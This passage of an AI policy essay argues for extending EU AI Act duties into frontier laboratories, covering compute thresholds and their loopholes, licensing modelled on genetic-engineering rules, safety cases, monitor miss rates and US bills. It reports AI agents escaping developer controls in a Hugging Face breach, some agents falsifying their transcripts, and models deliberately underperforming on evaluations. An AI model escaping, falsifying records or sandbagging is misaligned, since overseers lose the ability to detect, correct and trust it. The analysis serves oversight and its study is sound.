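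The reporting duty also needs its own definition of a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* offers a good template. It would make certain observable events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The duty would fall on the developer and cover models still in training. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had little room to decide that the RubyGems incident was not serious enough to report.

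A carelessly drafted extension of the Act could do real damage to ordinary research. Researchers often publish code and models with their papers on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that they may already be liable under the Act for doing so, even though the Act is meant to leave science alone. An extension should therefore apply only to systemic-risk models and leave both research exclusions intact for everything else. It could also state that publishing a less capable model with a paper does not count as placing it on the market. A university group that trains small models, or studies a frontier model through a company's public interface, would then have no new duties.

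A few scientific projects would still fall under the rules, such as interpretability research inside a frontier company on its strongest model. Regulators could follow REACH, whose lighter regime for science requires small quantities and controlled conditions as well as a scientific purpose. They would let researchers choose their questions but require them to contain the model, since a frontier model that escapes from an interpretability experiment is as dangerous as one that escapes from product development.

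## Which projects the rules would cover

Extending the Act's duties into the laboratory would help only if they applied to the right projects. That depends on the trigger, the test that determines which projects a law covers. A trigger aimed at loss of control should cover a dangerous project before training produces a model that could evade its developer, and exclude the far larger number of projects that could never produce one. Outsiders should also be able to check whether a project meets the test, because otherwise a developer could declare itself exempt.

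No single measure does all of this well. A model's danger depends on what it can do, which nobody can measure until the model exists. Developers know their budgets and computing power in advance, but both are only loosely related to danger.

### The Act's presumption and its exceptions

The Act relies mainly on computing power. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them at $10^{25}$ FLOP of training compute, so no test is needed. The Commission's *Recital 111* page describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability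 and the threshold as only an initial one.

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or it learns that the model will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect a provider to estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify then if the estimate is over the threshold. The main advantage of using compute as a trigger for rules on loss of control is that the developer can estimate it before the model exists.

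When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe. That is sensible for loss of control, since a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by promising good containment.

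Lawyers disagree about whether the capabilities alone are enough for the Act's rules to cover a model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the model must also present "systemic risk" as the Act defines it, whereas the Commission treats the capabilities as enough unless the provider shows otherwise. The disagreement matters for internal models because the definition requires that the risk can spread through products built on the model, and this arguably can't happen if the model never leaves its developer. A law on loss of control should drop that requirement.

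The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Recital 111 adds the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. Of these criteria, autonomy and tool access are the most relevant to loss of control. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could use this power on ESM3, a biology model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold.

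But the Commission can designate a model only if it knows about it, and developers don't have to report models below the threshold. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt a designation. The Commission appointed the panel only in June 2026, and the panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

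The threshold is easier to change than most of the Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust it when necessary by a delegated act, which alters details of a law without reopening the rest. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief governments that September on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April 2026. The July 2026 text still sets the threshold at $10^{25}$.

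### Working out training compute

For a large "dense" language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the Commission accepts a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and $D$ is the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to predict each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

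Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data:

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

The presumption covers it by a wide margin. With 100 billion parameters and the same data, the total is $9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the $10^{25}$ threshold. If reinforcement learning adds 30%, the total becomes $1.17 \times 10^{25}$ and the presumption applies, though an addition of a little over 11% would be enough.

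A company can instead calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days to train the larger model but about six days for the smaller model's reinforcement learning. That second run, which takes the smaller model over the threshold, could therefore start and finish within the two-week limit for notification. The requirement to notify "without delay" ought to prevent this, and under the guidelines providers should keep monitoring their expected total. A clearer rule would require notice before any run that would cross the threshold.

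The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in either direction. A company that honestly reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ may have used $1.17 \times 10^{25}$, a difference as large as the whole reinforcement-learning stage in the example. Requiring notice from about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$, the threshold divided by 1.3, would deal with most near misses with little added burden.

As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used for fine-tuning, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) had already concluded from Recital 111. It also includes compute used to generate private synthetic data, even samples that the developer discards. The rule excludes compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments that only inform the staff, and the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

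### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If a capability takes $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP today and efficiency doubles every year, a developer could reach it with $10^{25}$ in two years and avoid the presumption. The largest runs also keep growing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier, while a capable model becomes easier to train below it.

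The number of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is growing quickly. By July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), developers had officially reported one such model available in the EU, and outside estimates added a handful. Epoch AI has since identified 33 disclosed models at or above that level and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number is now certainly higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

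Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$, a common suggestion, would help only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would exceed that level by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. It assumed that the compute of the largest runs would grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months.

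A threshold could instead move with the frontier, for instance by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Epoch AI finds a historical median of three such notable models a year and projects 11 in 2030 in its middle scenario, which a regulator could handle. But a model that can evade its developer in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2028, when the threshold may have risen above it. The Act's concept of high-impact capabilities has the same flaw, since the Commission does not treat it as a fixed level. A moving threshold is useful for finding new dangers, but a model should stay covered until someone shows that it is safe to exempt it.

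Reinforcement learning counts towards total training compute but makes it a weaker measure. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that scaling laws allowed regulators to predict roughly what a pretraining run of a given size would produce. Such predictions are less reliable for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their compute is also harder for outsiders to estimate. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, but it does not do this for reasoning models. Outsiders could not reliably distinguish $9 \times 10^{24}$ from $1.17 \times 10^{25}$ with this method, so a regulator would need the company's own records.

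A bigger gap is that the Act does not count computation at the time of use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of a capability that might take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only $10^{24}$ in one that tries repeatedly or reasons for longer. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to produce a token, so 10,000 copies of the 100-billion-parameter model, each writing 100 tokens a second for a year, would use about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 70% of the compute used to pretrain it. If those copies were doing AI research, none of that compute would count toward the threshold unless their output went into training. Ansari concludes that training compute is useful for a first screening but that the rules cannot rely on it alone.

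Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, lets a developer transfer capability to a model trained with much less compute. The Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model toward the student's total. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model uses $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. A student with 50 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens that include them, using $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The student's total is $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, well below the threshold, although its parent used nearly ten times as much.

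The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this, because their broad notion of a model's lifecycle seems to include versions that the provider distils from it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, takes the view that smaller variants inherit the original's status, at least for deciding whether they are general-purpose models. That might cover a company that distils its own model, but is unlikely to cover one that distils a competitor's. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) lists distillation among the ways a developer could game the threshold. A new law could avoid the need to know the original model's exact compute by presuming that a distilled model belongs in the same class as the original until the developer shows that it lacks the relevant capabilities.

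A company can avoid the rules even more easily by building on someone else's published weights. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third is $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A company could use more compute than the Act's threshold on reinforcement learning without taking on a provider's duties, whereas one that used the same amount to train a new model would have them all. The one-third rule suits companies that adapt a model for customer service, but it makes little sense for large runs meant to make a frontier model more autonomous. An absolute limit on the added compute, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, would be safer.

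### Other things a law could measure

Most alternatives to training compute do better on one of the three tests and worse on another. They differ most in who holds the information and how early it exists.

| Trigger | Who measures | When | How a developer could stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, from its planned chips and data | Before pretraining, then throughout training | Distil a larger model, train more efficiently, or rely on computation at the time of use |
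| Capability | The developer or outside evaluators | Once there is a model to test, with forecasts earlier | Make the model underperform, or test it late and badly |
| Automated AI research | The developer, from its agents' logs | During internal use | Relabel research as routine engineering, or have staff approve everything without reading it |
| Company spending | The developer's accountants and auditors | Each year or quarter | Move costs to partners, or use cheaper methods |
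| Company's total compute | The developer and its cloud suppliers | Each quarter, before any particular run | Divide the work between affiliates, or use undeclared chips |

**Capability** is the most closely related of these criteria to the danger. A law could cover any model that can work alone for long periods, get around monitors or copy itself to other computers. Article 51 already allows for benchmarks, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat compute as the basic trigger for notification until the Commission adds others. Capability is difficult to measure, however. If the law covered models with a METR time horizon of more than 24 hours, an error of the size discussed earlier, a factor of 2.3, would mean that a model measured at 24 hours might have a true time horizon anywhere between about 10 and 55 hours. *Red Teaming AI Policy* also warns that developers could calibrate a model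 to underperform on the benchmarks that decide its classification.

Testing only the finished model could also be too late, because the model might have escaped during training. Regulators could reduce the delay by requiring tests at set points during training and by using forecasts. The European Commission already invites providers to submit forecast benchmark results, for example from scaling analyses, when they argue that a model will not be among the most advanced. Regulators could also use such forecasts to bring a model under the rules, though the forecasts are probably least reliable for abilities that appear during reinforcement learning.

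Choosing whether to define coverage by a number or by a capability resembles the older choice between rules and principles. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce than principles, but date quickly, while principles adapt better. They recommend starting mainly with principles for frontier safety, under close supervision, and becoming more specific as regulators learn. That is good advice for deciding what a developer must do, but less so for deciding whether the developer is covered. If a company can spend a year disputing whether the rules cover it, it may finish the model before the dispute is settled. For coverage, a slightly wrong numerical threshold therefore seems better than a principle that nobody can apply in time.

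**Automated AI research** is a natural trigger because it is where a model could affect its successors. A law might cover a developer once AI had doubled the speed of its research, but METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times, so a threshold of 2 would be open to dispute. It would be easier to measure the compute a developer spends on agents that design experiments, or that can change the code or data used to train a frontier model. Large companies already keep the necessary logs for billing and security. Someone would still have to define which tasks count as research, and developers would have an incentive to define them narrowly.

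**Company-based triggers** avoid arguments about where one model ends and the next begins. Caputo observes that regulators have relied on knowing the few companies at the frontier, and expects this to become harder if progress comes from many methods rather than very large pretraining runs. Spending is simple to audit but is a weak indicator of capability. According to Epoch AI, comments from Anthropic suggest that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which many ordinary companies could afford. A spending threshold low enough to catch a run of that size would also catch a lot of harmless software development.

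Total compute is a better measure of the company. One H100 chip at half its peak speed performs about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations a year, so about 6,400 of them would reach a trigger of $10^{26}$ FLOP a year. The total would include experiments, distillation and the computation agents use, so a developer could not escape the rules by moving work from one category to another. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 set a similar trigger for data centres, at a theoretical capacity of $10^{20}$ operations a second, in addition to its threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP for models. At full speed, a centre of that size could reach the EU threshold in about 28 hours.

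The total should include only compute used to develop or run general-purpose models, because otherwise the rules would cover weather services and companies that recommend videos. It should also include rented chips and combine the compute of all companies under the same control. *Red Teaming AI Policy* notes that training spread across many devices can make compute very hard to measure, which might give a developer a reasonable excuse for not knowing that it had crossed a threshold. A duty to keep a record of compute would remove that excuse, but inspectors would still need a way to check the record.

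### Combining triggers

A law that uses several triggers should cover any project that meets at least one of them. If a project had to meet both a compute threshold and a capability threshold, its developer could escape by staying below either. Suppose the compute threshold misses one dangerous project in five and the capability threshold misses one in four. If meeting either is enough and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in twenty. The real figure would be higher because the mistakes are related. For example, a small developer with a very efficient method would stay below the compute threshold and might be the least likely to test its model thoroughly, so both thresholds could miss its project.

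Using more triggers also catches more harmless projects, which is tolerable if the first duties are light. A company above a total-compute threshold might only have to register and give notice of its largest planned runs. Crossing the training-compute threshold would require a risk assessment before pretraining. The strictest duties would begin when tests or forecasts showed dangerous capabilities, or when the company gave agents a substantial part of its AI research. A law that capped compute outright would need the same counting rules, but regulators would have to apply them more accurately, since a mistake would forbid a project instead of adding some paperwork.

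The numbers would be guesses at first, and legislators should expect to change them. Article 51 requires the Commission to update its threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline, which helps explain why a figure chosen in 2023 still applies. A new law could require the Commission to confirm or replace each number every year and publish its reasons. The Commission would also need to keep its power to designate individual models, because a small team that gets dangerous results from downloaded weights might not meet any of these triggers.

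## Permission before training or use

Under the AI Act, a developer whose project meets one of these triggers can go ahead without permission. Even a signatory of the Code of Practice judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office can read the signatory's reasoning but does not have to agree with it. Requiring authorisation would move the decision to a public body, and the developer could not begin until that body gave permission.

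Requiring permission matters most when the evidence is unclear. A company has reason to go ahead because it keeps the revenue if the model works but bears only part of the harm if it loses control of the model, and it knows that its rivals face the same choice. Regulators tend to err toward caution because the public blames them for a disaster but seldom notices when a useful model arrives late. The regulators' bias is probably better when the harm may be irreversible.

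OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but attention then shifted to making companies publish safety frameworks. The breakouts of 2026 revived the idea of licensing. That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter asking US Senate leaders for binding standards set by government instead of companies, and for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

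### From notice to licence

The lightest form of control is notification. The developer tells the regulator about a project, and the regulator can ask questions but can't prevent the project from starting. The Act's two-week rule for systemic-risk models works this way.

A waiting period gives the regulator time to object before a project goes ahead. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a binding version, the developer could proceed on day 31 unless the regulator had objected, so an overworked regulator would let through projects it had not reviewed.

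Under a licensing system, a developer cannot start training or using a model until the regulator agrees. A licence can cover a company or a single training run. Licensing a company lets the regulator examine security, staff and monitoring once, which suits developers whose runs overlap, but it reveals little about any particular model. Licensing each run would catch more unexpected problems but require the regulator to make far more decisions. The two can also be combined, so that a company qualifies once and then needs separate permission only for its riskiest projects. The EU has regulated genetic engineering in roughly this way for decades.

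### The precedent in genetic engineering

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which includes creating, growing, storing and destroying them behind protective measures. Its scope is nearly the opposite of the AI Act's, because it applies in the laboratory from the first experiment, whether or not anyone plans a product, and largely stops applying once the organism is on the market under another EU law with a similar risk assessment.

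A laboratory must notify the national authority before it first uses its premises for this work. It then assesses each planned activity and places it in one of four classes.

| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No further notice; the laboratory keeps its assessment on file |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory gives notice. It can start at once if it has already notified class 2 or higher work there and has any consent required; otherwise it waits 45 days, and silence counts as permission |
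| 3 | Moderate | The authority must consent in writing, within 45 days for premises with an earlier consent at the same level or higher, or within 90 days for others |
| 4 | High | The same as class 3 |

Each class has a matching level of containment. A class 4 laboratory needs an airlock, negative air pressure and filters on the air going in and out, none of which class 1 requires. If the right class is in doubt, the stricter measures apply until the authority agrees that there is enough evidence to relax them. The authority also checks the laboratory's own classification. It can ask for more information, which pauses the review period, and it can attach conditions, limit how long the work may last or suspend work in progress.

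This sorting by risk keeps the number of hard decisions small. Between June 2009 and June 2014, Austria received 74 notifications in class 1, 137 in class 2, six in class 3 and none in class 4, according to national returns compiled by the European Commission. Only the six in class 3, fewer than 3% of the total, needed consent. The pattern was similar across the Union, though EU Monitor reproduces a finding that work in the two highest classes was increasing. The rules also became lighter with experience. The Belgian Biosafety Server's *EU Regulatory Framework* explains that the 2009 directive has simpler procedures and shorter notification periods than the 1990 original.

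The European Commission's *Experience of Member States with Directive 2009/41/EC* (2026) records no reported accidents in any country from 2022 to 2024. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because an "accident" must involve a significant release that could be hazardous, and most authorities leave that judgment to biosafety officers. Five countries reported lesser incidents, such as power cuts, equipment failures and minor leaks. Inspectors also found laboratories that had started work without notification or had used facilities not approved for the required level of containment.

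The analogy with AI fails first at classification. A microbiologist can begin with official lists that rank known organisms by the disease they cause. No such list exists for models, and a new model's abilities are uncertain until it has been trained. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal, would have government agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with safeguards for each level and loss of control among the hazards. Writing the levels would be much easier than knowing which safeguards are enough, because AI safeguards are less well understood than a laboratory's air filters and a model, unlike a bacterium, may search for gaps in them.

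Containment also interferes more with AI research than with research on microbes. Researchers can study a dangerous microbe inside a sealed room, but an agent that helps with AI research is useful largely because it can reach the company's code and computers. The Directive's procedure is therefore a good model for an AI law, but its technical standards are not.

### Four decisions on one model

A model would need permission at four points. This assumes that the AI Office decides on applications, with advice from the Act's scientific panel, and that the developer has already registered its company and data centres.

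**The application before pretraining** would mostly concern the developer, because nobody can judge the safety of a model that does not exist yet. The developer would describe the planned training compute, a forecast of the model's capabilities based on smaller models, the security around the weights, the points at which it will pause to test, and the results that would make it stop. The AI Office would ask whether the developer could detect and contain a model considerably more capable than the forecast. If the Office refused permission, the developer could improve the plan or train a smaller model that needs no permission.

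Developers will object that approval is slow. A 45-day wait would lengthen the 84-day training run described earlier by more than half if the chips stood idle throughout, but a company can apply while the cluster is busy with another job. A late change of plan could still be expensive, and frontier time horizons grow by about 30% in 45 days if they double every four months. The Directive's record partly supports the objection. Nine countries reported problems with notifications, including deadlines missed for lack of staff, so a legal deadline helps only if the authority can meet it.

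**The checkpoint during training** belongs between pretraining and reinforcement learning, just before the model begins to act. The developer would submit its test results and evidence that the training environments are sealed, ideally including a failed attempt by outsiders to break out. If the results stayed within the forecast, the developer would only have to notify the AI Office to continue training. If the model exceeded the forecast by more than an agreed margin, training would pause until the AI Office consented. Reinforcement learning can finish in days, so the margin has to be set in the original permission. A pause loses little work because developers regularly save copies of the weights and can resume from them. After a refusal, the developer would store the weights securely and run only the tests that the AI Office allowed.

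**Approval for internal deployment** is probably the most valuable of the four for preventing loss of control, and it would apply even if the developer never intended to sell the model. The application would specify the agents' tasks, the number of copies, the systems they could reach and the monitoring. It would include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this use is acceptably safe. The AI Office could, for example, approve the use for six months on condition that no agent can change the monitoring software. If it refused, the model would stay in sealed testing and the developer could apply again for a narrower use. The law would have to limit what counts as testing, because otherwise a company could call most of its research a test. It could, for instance, cap the number of copies and forbid the company to use their output in other projects.

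**Approval for release** would require an updated safety case that covers the tools customers might attach and includes the record of internal use. Publishing the weights should require stronger evidence than offering the model through the company's own servers. If the regulator refuses release for reasons other than misuse by customers, it should also reconsider the permission for internal use. Otherwise, the company might keep giving its most sensitive work to a model that the regulator considered too hard to control to release to the public.

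The AI Office would have to give written reasons for each refusal, and the developer could challenge the refusal in court. The activity should remain stopped until the court rules, since the developer could otherwise finish the training run before then.

A common objection to licensing is that it protects incumbents, and the Directive partly supports this. A laboratory with an earlier consent gets its decision within 45 days, while a newcomer may wait 90. An established AI company would also have staff who had already written successful applications. One reply is that few companies can afford runs of this size anyway; the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States. But training a given capability gets cheaper every year, and licensing would slow the companies that might soon join those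 five. Legislators could reduce the incumbents' advantage by setting the same deadlines for everyone, publishing successful safety cases with the sensitive parts removed, and not limiting the number of licences.

### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case consists of a claim about an activity in a stated setting, the evidence, and an argument that connects them. Operators in nuclear power and offshore oil have long written such cases. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until a test or record can support each one. A reviewer can accept every test result and still reject the case because a step in the argument is missing.

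A developer might want to use a new model as a coding agent on its own network for six months. Its main claim might be that staff could reverse any loss of control over the model within a day. The developer could support this by arguing either that the model is unable to escape or that the safeguards would stop it.

**"The model lacks the capability."** The argument might run as follows:

1. To stay out of control, an agent would have to leave its restricted environment, obtain computing power elsewhere and hide for long enough to keep it.
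2. In tests, the model reliably fails at one or more of these steps.
3. It therefore cannot escape for long, even if it tries.

The Hugging Face breach makes this hard to claim for frontier models. OpenAI's agents completed the first step and came uncomfortably close to completing the second. Some also falsified their transcripts, which could help with the third.

Suppose that a model nevertheless fails most tests of the hardest step. If that step would take a skilled person 240 hours and the model has a time horizon of 24 hours, the METR curve with $\beta = 1$ gives its chance of success in one attempt as

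$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 240/24} = \frac{1}{11} \approx 9\%$$

Ten independent attempts would then have a 61% chance of at least one success, since $1 - (10/11)^{10} \approx 0.61$. If the true horizon were 55 hours, which is within the possible measurement error, each attempt would have a 19% chance. The curve is unreliable this far from the tasks researchers have measured, and each failed attempt would give staff a chance to notice. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why failing a test most of the time is poor evidence of inability when thousands of copies will be running. The model might also have underperformed in the tests on purpose.

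A developer can argue that its safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to escape. This argument depends on the claims that monitors would detect an attempt, that staff would respond before the model did serious damage, and that the model could not disable either safeguard. For evidence, the developer can instruct the model to attack a simulated copy of the network and count how many attempts the monitors catch.

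The number of tests limits what they can prove. If the monitors catch all of $n$ attempts, the highest miss rate $p$ still consistent with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand attempts without a miss are therefore still consistent with a miss rate as high as 0.3%. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a miss.

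Adding a second monitor helps less than it appears to. If one monitor misses 5% of attacks and another misses 10%, together they miss 0.5% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the second monitor misses half of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 2.5%. In an attack the size of the one on Hugging Face, with about 700 agents making one attempt each, three or four attempts would go undetected at the lower rate and about 17 at the higher one. Monitors that read the same written reasoning are likely to make the same mistakes.

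The simulated attacks also have to resemble what the model would do in a real escape attempt, and repeating them cannot show that they do. Monitoring is getting harder, according to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, so a safety case that was sound for one model may not be sound for its successor. Each approval should therefore cover one model and expire after a few months.

Today's evidence could probably support a case for running a few copies in a sealed environment, with a person approving every change they propose, but it could not support a case for running thousands of agents that have internet access and can alter training code. An authority that followed the Directive's rule on doubtful cases would approve the first use and wait for better evidence on the second.

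### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator that reads safety cases will usually know less about the model than the people who wrote them. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. They therefore advise that the law state a principle, such as keeping reliable control of the model, and require developers to show how they will follow it. A safety case suits this approach because the developer, who knows more about the model, has to do the explaining.

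The weak point of an approval requirement is the review of applications, because a regulator without enough experts might approve whichever ones are best written. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the strength of such a requirement is limited by the capacity of the agency that runs it, here CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. It adds that a government-run assessment of five laboratories could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Biosafety authorities face a similar problem with a much older technology. France and Luxembourg, for example, have found it hard to keep dedicated expertise.

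Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle the uncertainty that principles create. That is reasonable for OpenAI or Google but less so for a new company, which would gain more from knowing exactly what to submit. They accept that some requirements could be specific from the start. For loss of control, obvious candidates are a ban on open internet access during reinforcement learning and a requirement that agents cannot edit their own logs. A junior official could check either one, leaving the experts more time for the argument.

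### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three proposals that would give a regulator some of these powers. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that all three have much the same structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in whether a developer needs permission, and at what stage.

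The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, and Trahan has since revised it. In the original version, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to verify developers' work, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes a power to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The government could use such a power before a model is released, but only in an emergency. Developers could begin without permission, and the government would have to identify the danger itself.

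Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a conventional licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A company could still train a model and use it internally without approval, which is also the AI Act's main weakness on loss of control. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations for testing.

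The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators inside the companies test models before internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three, partly because it also covers the pace of development and developers' liability. The draft corresponds most closely to the last two of the four decisions above. Pretraining would apparently not need separate approval, although the regulator could require limits on what goes into developing a model.

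How much these powers achieve depends on who has to prove what. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with the same harm levels. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), it would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The draft counts a model evading its developer's controls as a risk, but officials could rarely show that such an evasion was imminent, and once they could, it might be too late to prevent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft arguably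 makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

The worked safety case suggests why it matters so much who has the burden of proof. Evidence too weak to show that a model is safe will usually also be too weak to show that it is about to cause a disaster. On the same test results, a regulator could refuse the model if the developer had to prove safety, but would have to allow it if the government had to prove imminent danger.

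At first, the SAFE AI Act would put the burden of identifying danger on the government. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, frontier time horizons would grow about 23-fold if they kept doubling every four months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but these are for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Until the other measures took effect, the Secretary would have to identify such a danger without most of the tests the bill is meant to provide.

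## Duties while AI is used inside the laboratory

An approval for internal deployment might last six months, during which a company's agents would take far more actions than any regulator could review. Control would therefore depend on what the company does every day. Legislators can also impose daily duties without first requiring approval, as California has done. These duties matter most where companies use AI to do AI research.

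### Why automated AI research gets special attention

Companies use their own models for legal work and recruitment as well as for research. Research stands out because it can speed up AI progress and because it tends to reduce how much of the work people check. A simple formula shows how the two are connected. Suppose a project used to take one unit of time, of which a share $r$ was human review and a share $w$ was everything else. If agents now do everything else $s$ times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by

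$$S = \frac{1}{r + w/s}$$

If review takes 10% of a project's original time and agents do the rest 20 times faster than people, the project goes about 6.9 times faster. Doubling the agents' speed would raise that to 8.2, but halving the review would raise it to 10.5. If agents were no faster than people, halving the review would speed up the project by only 5%. The faster the agents become, the more a company gains by checking less. Other delays, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would shrink the gain without removing it.

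Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Catastrophic Liability* that companies may use their best systems internally for long periods to help build successors, with less and less human oversight and no regulator able to see it. They compare this to Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formally correct procedures. The comparison is useful for drafting duties because a company can have every required document on file and still ignore what its staff know.

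Pistillo notes that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk". OpenAI nevertheless set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028.

### What the Code requires and what it leaves to companies

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must always assess loss of control, which the Code links to models "autonomously creating or improving" other models, so they almost certainly have to evaluate this capability. They must also send the AI Office a Model Report describing how they use the model to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. The report also outlines their plans for the next six months, including any use of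 other AI to improve the model.

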